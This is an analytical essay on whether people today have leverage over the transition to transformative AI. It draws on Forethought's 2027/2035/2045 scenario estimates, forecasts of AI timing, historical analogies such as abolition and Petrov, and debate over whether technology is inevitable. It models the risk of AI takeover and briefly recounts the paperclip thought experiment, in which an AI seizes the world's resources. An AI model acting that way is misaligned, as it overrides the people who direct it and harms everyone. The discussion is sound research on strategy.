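MacAskill argues that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the present period of roughly 10,000 years. Spread evenly, that is 0.1% per century, the same as Karnofsky's prior and far higher than MacAskill's own starting point. Evidence on AI timing then helps to distinguish the coming decades from the rest of that period, which growth alone could not do.

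MacAskill also expects critical technologies, such as AI, to appear in times of rapid invention. That seems right, but its implications for leverage are less clear, because rapid invention also gives people less time to prepare for each technology.

If progress doubles in speed, people encounter twice as many critical technologies in a working life but have half as long to prepare for each. If their influence over a technology is proportional to preparation time, their total influence stays the same. If it grows only with the square root of that time, they have about 0.71 times as much influence over each technology, and their total influence rises by a factor of 1.4. Faster progress therefore raises leverage to the extent that the first months of work on a problem do most of the good, or that the same work helps with several technologies. Where preparation depends on slow steps, such as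 negotiating a treaty or training a generation of specialists, halving the time could remove more than half of people's influence over each technology, in which case their total influence would fall.

MacAskill answered his own argument by saying that rapid change defeats long-term plans and removes the advantage longtermists have in stable times, when others neglect the far future. The point about neglect has some force here, because if transformative AI will arrive within most people's lifetimes, self-interest gives governments and voters a reason to care about it, and longtermists are no longer the only ones concerned with it. But as Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on*, the world is not yet taking the possibility of a near-term intelligence explosion very seriously, so those who do still have outsized influence.

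The point about planning depends on how long the plan takes. Ord describes how different the world might be if transformative AI arrives in 2035, nine years after he was writing. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. By 2035 other companies might lead, unemployment might have reached double digits, and an unknown president would be serving the second term after the current one. His most instructive example is the American restriction on exporting advanced chips to China. The restriction may preserve an American lead if AI arrives soon, but by 2035 China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and may be ahead.

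So someone deciding whether to support export controls needs to know when transformative AI will arrive just to tell whether they would help or hurt. This is a problem for premise 5, and the timing evidence hasn't solved it. The AI Futures Project moved its expectations by more than a year between August and November 2026. A plan that takes less than a year, such as testing a model that a company is about to release, can succeed despite errors of that size. A ten-year plan can't easily do so unless it would be useful on almost any date. MacAskill's reply therefore does little to weaken the case for work aimed at the next year or two, but fast progress also makes that the only kind of work available.

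### Three dates for the transition

Even if people have some leverage over the transition, it remains open whether they have more when it comes sooner. Many people think so, because fewer others are working on the problem now and a hurried transition seems more dangerous. In a January 2026 research note from Forethought, Mia Taylor and MacAskill examined this question by comparing worlds in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

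In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops transformative AI first. Better software drives a rapid rise in capabilities, and governments have adopted little AI and signed no binding treaties about it. In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it, and institutions have had a decade to get used to AI. In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, the AI safety field has had nearly twenty more years to learn and grow, and capabilities probably rise more slowly once AI research is automated.

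Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways of doing good. People can lower the risk that AI takes over, or they can improve the future that follows if it does not. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding a takeover and *K* the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where a future after takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. The expected value of the future is then *P* × *K*. If an action raises *P* to *P*′ and *K* to *K*′, the gain is

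(*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*).

Takeover impact is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future it protects. Trajectory impact is the improvement in the future multiplied by the chance of reaching it. People who argue that early arrival of transformative AI gives more leverage usually consider only how much the risk could be reduced. But lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth more if the future without a takeover is likely to be good.

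To estimate *K* they multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on those above it in the table, and gave their own figures separately.

| Probability, if there is no AI takeover | Estimate by | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly all resources | Taylor | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| | MacAskill | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | Taylor | 97% | 96% | 95% |
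| | MacAskill | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | Taylor | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| | MacAskill | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and bargain well with others | Taylor | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| | MacAskill | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future, *K*, as they report it** | Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| | MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's top left figure, 76%, illustrates her method. She thinks that if AI arrives in 2027, China has a 10% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, and the United States has an 85% chance. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% after a Chinese victory and 22% after an American one. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. She thinks a later arrival makes an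 American coup less likely but a Chinese victory more likely, so the middle date comes out best.

They conclude that the future is worth about 30–50% more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027, and 55–90% more than if it is 2045. The upper end of the second range seems to rest on a multiplication error. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but she gives 0.14. With the corrected product, her 2035 future is worth 75% more than her 2045 one instead of 93%. The correction doesn't change the order of the three dates.

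Taylor and MacAskill name extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of an early date, and the influence of authoritarian states as the main thing that lowers the value of a late one. The row on concentration of power contributes surprisingly little. Moving the date from 2027 to 2035 raises Taylor's total by about 5% through that row, and by 25% through the rows on values and reflection together. Part of that larger effect reflects the same worry, since both of them count rule by, say, a hundred people under values. But Taylor calls her figures in the last two rows illegible guesses, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last one. Their estimates of whether people with good enough values will hold power differ by a factor of more than three, far more than either of them thinks the date matters. The comparison between dates is still usable only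 because each of them is consistently optimistic or pessimistic.

### Researchers, funders and the effect of a year's delay

On Taylor's figures, someone who could lower the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in a 2035 transition should focus on a 2027 transition instead only if she could lower the risk there by at least about 1.3 points. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is about 1.5 points.

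Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet this condition. When time is short, people who already understand the problem are scarce, and many of them work at or with the leading companies. Funders are in a different position because new organisations take time to build and new researchers take time to train, so nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years. Funders would also have more money by 2035. The effective altruism community, to which many longtermists belong, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. A slower transition might also give funders a long period in which to hire as many human-level AI researchers as they could pay for. However, governments and other donors would be spending more too, and the remaining risk would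 probably be smaller. On balance, Taylor and MacAskill advise funders to plan for dates nearer 2035.

For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, they tentatively recommend planning for later dates, such as 2045. Such work matters only if takeover is avoided, which they think is more likely when the field has had longer to grow and capabilities rise more slowly. They could not decide whether the improvements themselves would be easier to make if transformative AI came later. People would understand the problem better by then, but the safety community would probably have less influence over the projects, because it has close ties to today's leading companies and would have weaker ones to a government programme or to developers in China.

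Forethought published this analysis as a rough research note. Taylor and MacAskill write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 future the most valuable of the three. They also consider some of their simplifying assumptions too strong, and they leave aside how probable each date is. For someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, that difference in probability outweighs a 50% leverage advantage for 2035.

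They defend the method, which is to count the value of the future one protects as well as the risk one reduces. That seems right, and it shows that earlier arrival doesn't automatically raise leverage. But the comparison assumes that people can change *P* or *K* by some amount on every date. It can show that leverage is perhaps one and a half times higher in one scenario than in another, but that difference is small compared with the disagreement over whether leverage is high in any of them.

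The evidence that made an early transition more probable arrived while the time to prepare for it was shrinking. When Forethought published the note in January 2026, the end of 2027 was 23 months away, and by late November it was 13 months away. A researcher who could start at once in January had nearly twice as long as one who starts now, and someone who needed six months to find a position has lost about half the useful time.

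### Whether riskier dates give more leverage

Ord thinks people should plan for the whole range of dates. He urges governments and academics to prepare more for early arrival, but he suspects that professionals already working on AI risk prepare for it too much and undervalue projects that take five years or more. A book of his own would take about five years from planning to having an effect, and he sees roughly a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, so the project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once doubted whether to write *The Precipice* for the same reason, and now thinks it is one of the best things he has done. He accepts that work on AI safety may be less neglected later, which can matter more than the chance of being too late.

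In a comment under the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but still thought that most people should focus on early dates. He gave a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. On his figures, a book that takes five years to write would keep about half its value, against Ord's 80%, though their milestones differ. That gap alone is too small to settle much. Greenblatt's other reasons are about leverage. He argues that fewer people are working on the problem now, that a transition involving today's companies and methods is easier to aim at, and that early transitions are riskier, so most kinds of work can achieve more.

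His last reason can favor focusing on either early or late transitions, and Delaney lists both versions. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will expect most of the danger to lie in unusually early transitions, so she should concentrate on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain will expect any survivors to have had a late transition, and may do more good by preparing for that case.

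Both conclusions follow from a simple model that Delaney refers to, where the probability of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases. The effect of a little more effort is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success, so it is greatest at *p* = 0.5 and small near 0 or 1.

| | *p* if AI arrives in 2035 | *p* if AI arrives in 2027 | *p*(1 − *p*) in 2035 | *p*(1 − *p*) in 2027 |
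|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.048 | 0.21 |
| Pessimist | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.048 |

Both think a transition in 2027 would be much more dangerous than one in 2035. For the optimist, effort changes the probability over four times as much if AI comes in 2027, which is more than enough to outweigh the 30–50% extra value Forethought places on the 2035 future. For the pessimist, effort changes it only about a fifth as much in 2027 as in 2035. So the danger of an early transition is a reason to think present leverage is high only if you believe the transition can probably still go well. Delaney finds the reasons for acting on early dates a bit stronger overall and suggests planning for a date at about the 30th percentile of one's forecast, but calls this very simplistic and says people in different jobs should aim at different dates.

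The post *Timelines to what?*, in the newsletter Multiplier, tries to quantify the whole calculation. It proposes that people estimate when the most important decisions about AI will be made, then weight each period by how much they could influence its decisions. For the timing, it uses figures endorsed by Greenblatt, which put roughly 15% of the decisions' total importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Even someone who thinks automated research is quite likely by 2028 can therefore expect most of the important decisions to come later.

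The writer then multiplies the figure for the period before 2029 by 3 and the figure for the period after 2036 by 1/3, to allow for leverage. This gives 45, 25, 20 and 13, or about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of the total. Before this weighting, the importance of the decisions had favoured the late period. The weighting moves the earliest period from the smallest share to the largest, which completely changes the advice.

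In one of the post's examples, the leverage multiplier determines whether someone should take a master's degree. The degree would occupy 2027 and 2028 and make her work 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Under Greenblatt's distribution, unadjusted for leverage, she gives up 15 points of importance while studying and gains 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18 afterwards, so she should enrol. A multiplier of 3 raises the loss to 45, so she should start work instead. The break-even multiplier is 18/15 = 1.2. The 3 comes from a 2024 survey at one organisation, on a slightly different question, and the writer says it may be totally wrong. If she worked on preventing takeover and could reduce the risk equally on any date, Forethought's estimates would imply a multiplier below 1 for an early date, and she should take the degree.

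Greenblatt also argued that work aimed at an early transition usually remains useful if the transition comes late, while work aimed at a late transition tends to be less useful if it comes early. Delaney makes a similar point, except for projects that can't be rushed at the end, such as building a movement. Zvi rejects plans that would take too long if the crucial events come in 2027, as well as plans with no fallback if they come later.

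Someone replying to Greenblatt disputed that this kind of work does little harm if the transition turns out to be distant. They thought that Anthropic and other companies had reasoned that AI was coming soon, so they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and had then pushed the forefront forward. If that account is right, believing that AI will arrive soon can help make it arrive sooner, and a company that acts on that belief leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

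## Whether people in past technological revolutions could steer them

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive cannot show whether anyone will be able to steer it. Earlier technological revolutions might, since historians know how they turned out and something about what people at the time tried to do. Ben Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk he gave in London in 2018, used them to question a common argument for working on AI. The argument has three premises:

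1. Effects that carry forward to future generations matter more than effects on the present alone.
2. Technology will probably make the distant future very different from today.
3. AI is likely to cause larger changes than most other technologies.

The conclusion is that working on AI is a good way to have leverage over the future.

Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, largely accepts the premises but denies that the conclusion follows. Steam engines, electricity, steel and the wheel all transformed the world, but he finds it very hard to imagine how anyone early in their development could have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. He says of an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well for the people of today that "it's really not clear you could have done all that much". He thinks people have leverage over an issue only if it could go either way, its outcome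 will last, and they can tell in advance which way is better. He says an issue's long-run importance is perhaps necessary for leverage but certainly not sufficient.

### How AI might offer more leverage than steam did

Garfinkel then asked whether AI gives people something to influence that steam did not. He considered instability, lock-in and accidents, and had doubts about all of them.

Competition between states to use AI could raise the risk of a great war. In a later interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel gave the example of underwater drones that track nuclear submarines. A state that could no longer count on its submarines to strike back would find it harder to deter an attack. But hardly anyone had studied whether AI would make war more likely, and he thought other new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles,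 might matter as much. For longtermists, it also matters whether a war would do permanent damage, and Garfinkel doubted that a mid-sized one would.

Decisions about how to design or govern AI might also last, as the American constitution and the outcome of the Second World War have. Garfinkel replies that very few decisions have had effects lasting more than a few centuries. Ancient Egypt was a great power for thousands of years, but its culture has little effect on the world today. It is also hard to know what to preserve when everything around it will change. He found it plausible that people will eventually hand so much control to machines that they can't take it back, but if that took a thousand years, he would not expect people today to have much control over how it happened. In 2018 he thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely any time soon, even if progress was fast.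 Recent forecasts weaken his doubt about timing but not his doubt about irreversibility, because transformative AI could arrive within a few years and people could still keep revising their decisions about it.

The remaining worry was that a very capable AI might do catastrophic harm that nobody intended. Garfinkel thought the published arguments for this were thin. Most came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and few critics had answered them point by point. The arguments relied on thought experiments, such as one in which a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible and it seizes the world's resources to do so. In these thought experiments, a system becomes very capable and then receives a goal, whereas in machine learning, developers give a system feedback while it is still becoming capable. Systems can also learn things that nobody can specify exactly,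 such as how to recognise a face, so he saw no clear reason why human preferences would be too subtle for them to learn.

Some commenters on the transcript thought he had underrated the difference between AI and earlier technologies. One wrote that an AI accident might well kill everyone, that safety research and policy could make this less likely, and that nothing in the industrial or agricultural revolutions was comparable. This seems the best reason to doubt the analogy. A bad steam engine could not have ended the human future, so *G*, the difference in value between the possible outcomes, may be far larger for AI. The worse outcome is also easier to identify, since a person can know that extinction would be bad without knowing anything else about the year 2250. But a large *G* doesn't show that anyone can change the probabilities much. Another commenter argued that people can build AI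 in many different ways, whereas a triangular wheel would not have worked.

Despite his doubts, Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about AI safety and governance as fields to work in. He knew of no sure way to improve the long-run future, so he thought a plausible way was better than most. Eight years ago, he estimated that probably fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on these problems with very long-term effects in mind. He mainly objected to people making a large bet on arguments nobody had yet worked out in detail.

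### What the Englishman could have known

In the interview, Lempel asked what an altruist in the industrial revolution might have tried. Garfinkel suggested helping the technology spread faster, speeding up economic growth, or influencing which country took the lead. England industrialised first and became extremely dominant, so it mattered who led, but Garfinkel noted that its dominance had faded considerably 200 years later. He also suspected that no individual, or even a large organisation, could have made much difference, because the institutions of the time may have been very hard to change.

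The Englishman could have lacked leverage for several reasons, with different implications for AI. Perhaps every path led to much the same industrial world. Perhaps the paths differed but the differences have since worn off, as Garfinkel thinks England's dominance largely has. Or perhaps some difference lasted, but nobody in 1780 could have known about it. Coal is a plausible example. The carbon dioxide from two centuries of burning it will affect the climate for thousands of years, but nobody in 1780 knew that the gas warms the planet. If coal was the important choice, the time was pivotal, but the Englishman, like MacAskill's hunter-gatherer, could have shaped the future and had no way to find out how.

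Garfinkel's example doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because he asks what the man could foreseeably have achieved, which would be little in all three. The agricultural revolution looks more like a case of ignorance. Garfinkel links it to more hierarchy, slavery and disease and to lower living standards, and he thinks it was so slow that people probably never noticed it. If ignorance was the main obstacle in both revolutions, people today may be better placed, since they are arguing about the dangers of AI before anyone has built the most powerful systems. But they could also be missing something as important as the effect of coal on the climate.

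### The campaign against the slave trade

The Englishman of 1780 also had options outside industry. In 1787 a small group in London founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the African Slave Trade. If he was 25 in 1780, he could have joined at 32 and been 52 when Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807. Parliament abolished slavery itself in 1833. If the campaign made a lasting difference, he had leverage in the 1780s, even though Garfinkel could see little for him to do about steam.

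MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023), a historian's review of the book, describes the debate behind this claim. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies had become less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits by showing that the Atlantic slave economy remained lucrative well into the 19th century. As The New York Review of Books notes, the historian Seymour Drescher called Britain's abolition of the trade "econocide". The claim about free-market ideas lasted longer, but Wyman-McCarthy reports that almost all scholars now at least imply that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

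MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose view is more cautious. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Brown says slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century despite industrialisation, but that he is not claiming abolition was "unlikely or highly contingent". In his account, many Britons already knew that slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. Then the American Revolution divided the political elite, and British and American politicians began blaming each other for slavery, which made it a political issue. According to Wyman-McCarthy, Brown stresses that the moment was contingent, while MacAskill stresses that the activists' choices were.

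If the American Revolution created the opening for Britain's antislavery movement, the same effort had more leverage in 1787 than it would have had in 1760. But other people might have taken that opening if the actual campaigners had not. Brown calls Thomas Clarkson the most important person in England for the movement, yet thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at the age of six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. If so, Clarkson's own contribution was smaller than his fame suggests, even if the movement's was enormous.

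80,000 Hours summarises another argument for contingency, that several persistent abolition movements should have arisen if abolition had been inevitable. Slavery existed in Greece, Rome, the Islamic world, South Asia, Korea and China, but only one such movement ever formed, in 18th-century Britain. This is some evidence for contingency, but it is weaker than it first appears. Someone who thinks industrial society was bound to end slavery would also expect the movement to begin in the first country to industrialise, and once Britain began pressing other countries to abolish slavery, no later movement was fully independent. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* adds that MacAskill plays down British opponents of slavery who were not Quakers and ignores philosophers such as Adam Smith. If antislavery ideas were that common, any particular activist was probably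 easier to replace, though Brown would reply that most people who held such ideas never acted on them.

Brown argues that Britain's example or force lay behind abolition everywhere else. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was the most powerful country in the world, and its diplomats and navy pressed Portugal, France and the Netherlands to stop trading in slaves. Garfinkel attributes British dominance to early industrialisation. If both are right, which country industrialised first did affect today's world, because it helped decide whose moral campaign spread. This could be true even though, as Garfinkel points out, England's dominance has faded, since the effects of a country's power can outlast the power. But someone in 1780 could hardly have planned for this, or had good reason to work on steam engines as a way to fight slavery.

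It is harder to say whether abolition changed the very long run. If slavery would otherwise have ended in 1950, the campaign spared millions of people an atrocity, but its effect may now be fading. To claim a lasting effect, a longtermist needs reason to think that slavery might have lasted indefinitely, or that ending it later would have left the world permanently worse. Brown's judgement that slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century is evidence only for a long delay in abolition.

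The abolitionists could at least tell which outcome was better, but they were worse at predicting how to reach it. Brown says they expected slavery to decline steadily once the slave trade stopped, and it did not. They then demanded a register of enslaved people to prevent smuggling, then milder treatment, then gradual emancipation, and finally immediate emancipation. Their campaign succeeded partly because they had decades to correct their mistakes, which people trying to steer a fast AI transition may not have.

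### Periods when choices matter most

Political scientists call moments like the 1780s critical junctures. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period must be short compared with the process it sets off, and the probability must be high compared with the periods before and after. Capoccia and Kelemen think it is a mistake to identify critical junctures by looking for big changes, as many scholars do, because people may have a real chance to change an institution and end up restoring it.

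A critical juncture is a short period in which choices suddenly matter much more. At a tipping point, a cause that has been building up for a long time finally produces a rapid change. Someone might still prevent that change just before it happens, but there is no short period in which choices matter much more. Industrialisation looks more like a tipping point, with thousands of inventors and investors adding to a process that none of them controlled. The years after the American Revolution look more like a critical juncture for the slave trade. The same years can be a critical juncture for one institution and an ordinary time for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether 1780 was critical in general.

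A critical juncture doesn't guarantee leverage. Suppose a political party's leaders normally have a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing its structure, but for one year have a 1 in 10 chance. That year is a critical juncture for the party, but it may make no difference to the far future. Powerful people also usually have most of the influence during critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen discuss the example of which side of the road people drive on. Politicians decided this in much of Europe, although economists have used it to illustrate how many small, random choices can settle a lasting standard. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French practice to other countries.

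According to *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, the literature on critical events lacks a theory of causality, so it is hard to know exactly what scholars mean when they call an event critical for an outcome. To show that a choice mattered, a historian has to establish what would have happened without it, which is especially hard when the choice prevented something.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

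On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) gives the usual account, in which his quick thinking averted a nuclear war. In the version in NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, he decided not to report the alarm to his superiors. If his decision did avert a war, it would be an extreme case of leverage without upheaval, since one man's judgement over a few minutes would have kept the world much as it was.

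The historical record supports only part of this story. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the computer apparently sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, as far as the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but the satellite's picture did not show a launch, so Petrov told the next command centre that the alarm was false. He thought an American attack out of the blue was unlikely and that a real one would involve more than a few missiles. He also knew that the system had been in service for less than a year and might be unreliable.

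Three more levels of command stood above him. More importantly, the Soviet Union did not plan to launch its missiles on a warning alone, and would have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory. At most, its leaders would that night have issued a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to pass through the system but does not launch any missiles. In January 1978 a radar unit in the Far East ran its computer in training mode without notifying its superiors, and an alarm about a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody began the launch procedure.

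Podvig concludes that a catastrophe in 1983 was extremely unlikely and that higher officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false in any case. He had almost no documents to work from and relied on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In an earlier post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he praised Petrov's courage in contradicting the computer and acknowledged that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. So there is good evidence that Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false and reported it as such, but not that he prevented a catastrophe.

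He could still have had considerable leverage. Suppose that confirming the alarm would have raised the chance of a full nuclear war by only 1 in 100,000. Garfinkel says it would be hard to be more than 99% confident that humanity would recover from such a war. Multiplying the two gives

10^-5 × 10^-2 = 10^-7,

or a ten-millionth of the value of the whole long-run future, for a few minutes' work. The first figure is invented, and Podvig's evidence would also fit a much lower one. But this leverage came with the post, and nobody outside the bunker could have used it.

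The people who designed the Soviet system probably mattered more than Petrov did. In the second half of the 1960s, a government commission considered launching on warning but recommended retaliating only after an attack. Podvig thinks this posture was perhaps the most important reason that false alarms didn't lead to disaster. Even this choice may have been partly forced, because the Soviet Union had no radars close enough to the United States to give its leaders time to decide.

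### The founding of lasting religions

Religions are a better example of leverage over thousands of years. Most people farmed for a living before and after Christianity and Islam spread, and both religions still influence how billions of people live. Garfinkel says choices about major religions are probably the most prominent examples of lock-in. He also discusses Confucianism, which competed with other philosophies in China's Warring States period and remains influential there. Because that period was a time of upheaval, Confucianism is better evidence that ideas can last than that people can have leverage in quiet times.

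People can also have a lasting influence without getting what they wanted. Garfinkel thinks modern interpretations of Confucianism are probably extremely different from the original ones, but he suspects that Confucius would find some parts of modern China closer to his hopes than they would have been if his teaching had not caught on. The framers of the American constitution might similarly be horrified by the power of today's presidents but pleased that the separation of powers has survived.

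Looking only at religions that lasted makes founding one seem far more effective than it was. Suppose one new teaching in 10,000 survives for a thousand years. A person who founded or supported one could then expect only a ten-thousandth of the influence Confucius had, unless she could tell which would succeed. That could still be a lot of leverage if the successful ones shape everything afterwards. But she would also need to know that her teaching would do good in a society she could not imagine, which Garfinkel thinks is very hard to guess.

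### What a handful of cases can prove

Abolition is fairly good evidence that people living through an industrial revolution could influence something important, even if they could do little about industry. One case can't show how often such opportunities arise or whether transformative AI will offer one. Even if the agricultural and industrial revolutions gave nobody any leverage over their course, two cases are too few to rule out leverage in a third. The rule that Ord used for lock-in would put the chance of it at 1/(2 + 2), or 25%. Counting steam and steel as separate cases adds little evidence, because they were parts of the same revolution.

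People also choose their examples by how things turned out. A technology that someone managed to stop or redirect early may never have become famous enough to appear on a list like Garfinkel's. Capoccia and Kelemen warn of the same problem in research on institutions, where scholars who study only crises that led to change miss those in which people's decisions prevented it. In his research on interwar Europe, Capoccia therefore compared democracies that collapsed with others that survived a crisis.

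Hindsight can mislead by making industrialisation look as if it had to happen roughly as it did, and by making Petrov look indispensable. Brown believes that small differences between individuals can have massive effects, but he is wary of saying what would have happened without them. If he is right, people in 1780 constantly changed the future but had very little leverage, because they mostly had no idea how their actions would change it.

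Lempel asked Garfinkel for an example of people influencing a technology a decade or more before it was developed, and he suggested genetic engineering. Scientists met in the 1970s to agree on ethical rules, long before the technology could have very large effects. Lempel, who knew the case better, said that some of the norms seem to have lasted, that others are out of date, and that the rules don't cover some experiments many people consider dangerous. The case is closer to AI than steam is, because people who understood the technology were already worried about it and tried to act together, though Lempel found it hard to say how much they had helped.

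## Outcomes that would come about whatever people do now

An outcome is overdetermined if it would come about under nearly every course open to present people. Its probability barely changes with what anyone does, so Δ*p* is close to zero in the formula leverage = *G* × (Δ*p*/Δ*r*). Leverage is therefore far lower than it would be if the stakes were the same but the outcome were still undecided.

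A likely outcome need not be overdetermined. A scheduled flight will almost certainly land safely, but the pilot could crash it at any moment. An outcome can also be impossible to influence without being likely, like the result of Wiblin's random number generator. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, gives the similar example of a coin that God will flip at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell. He uses it to argue that a high p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, does not by itself make work on AI safety worthwhile. He still thinks one person's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough to act on, since the outcome is undecided and his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. But if each person in a chain of four passes on a tenth of the influence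 they receive, only a ten-thousandth of it arrives.

People who say that the AI transition is out of our hands may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What present people cannot change | What they may still be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| The technology arrives regardless | That somebody builds transformative AI | Who builds it, on what terms and when |
| Things go well regardless | That the outcome is good | How soon the benefits come, and perhaps how good they are |
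| Things go badly regardless | That the outcome is bad | Perhaps the date |
| Someone else would do the work anyway | For any one person, that the work gets done | Whatever nobody else would do |

Only the two middle claims imply that the quality of the outcome is settled. Someone can, without contradiction, be certain that transformative AI will arrive and believe that people have enormous leverage over how it goes.

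### The case that the technology arrives regardless

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil (2025) think humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. In *The future of AI is already written*, they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will reach the valley floor. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

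Simultaneous invention suggests that some discoveries come about once the conditions are right, whoever makes them. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such coincidences were normal in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. AI also seems to have advanced when the conditions were right. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

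Isolated societies also arrive at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Both had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, currency, the number zero, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that problems often have only one efficient solution.

The last evidence Barnett and colleagues give is the record of bans. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. Regulators did restrict nuclear power, but Barnett and colleagues think this was easy because coal, oil and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute,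 and many countries built them. Human cloning is the hardest case for them. They reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view.

They conclude that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, although "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". They think AI that replaces workers entirely will be such a technology because it removes the limit human effort puts on output. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, but a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

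### How far the evidence goes

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had never lived, the world would have had cheap aluminium at about the same date, because Héroult independently invented the same process. But Hall and Héroult worked from the same chemistry and could expect to profit from the same demand, so their case isn't evidence of what would have happened if governments had changed the incentives for both of them.

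In *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, Drago objects that societies often fail to invent or use technologies that they could. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys, and the Maya built a paved road over sixty miles long, but nobody there used carts. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the 14th century.

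These cases weaken the claim that technologies come in a fixed order. They are much weaker evidence that people can choose the order, because a society may go without carts for centuries due to its terrain, animals or habits rather than by choice.

Another critic of the Mechanize essay argues that a few people and moments have outsized effects, so small differences should make histories diverge. The critic's examples include Petrov, though Podvig's research casts doubt on his importance, and movable type. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was poorly suited to a script with thousands of characters, and it transformed Europe instead. As in Brown's account of Britain, people did not choose this result, and they had no leverage over it because they could not foresee it.

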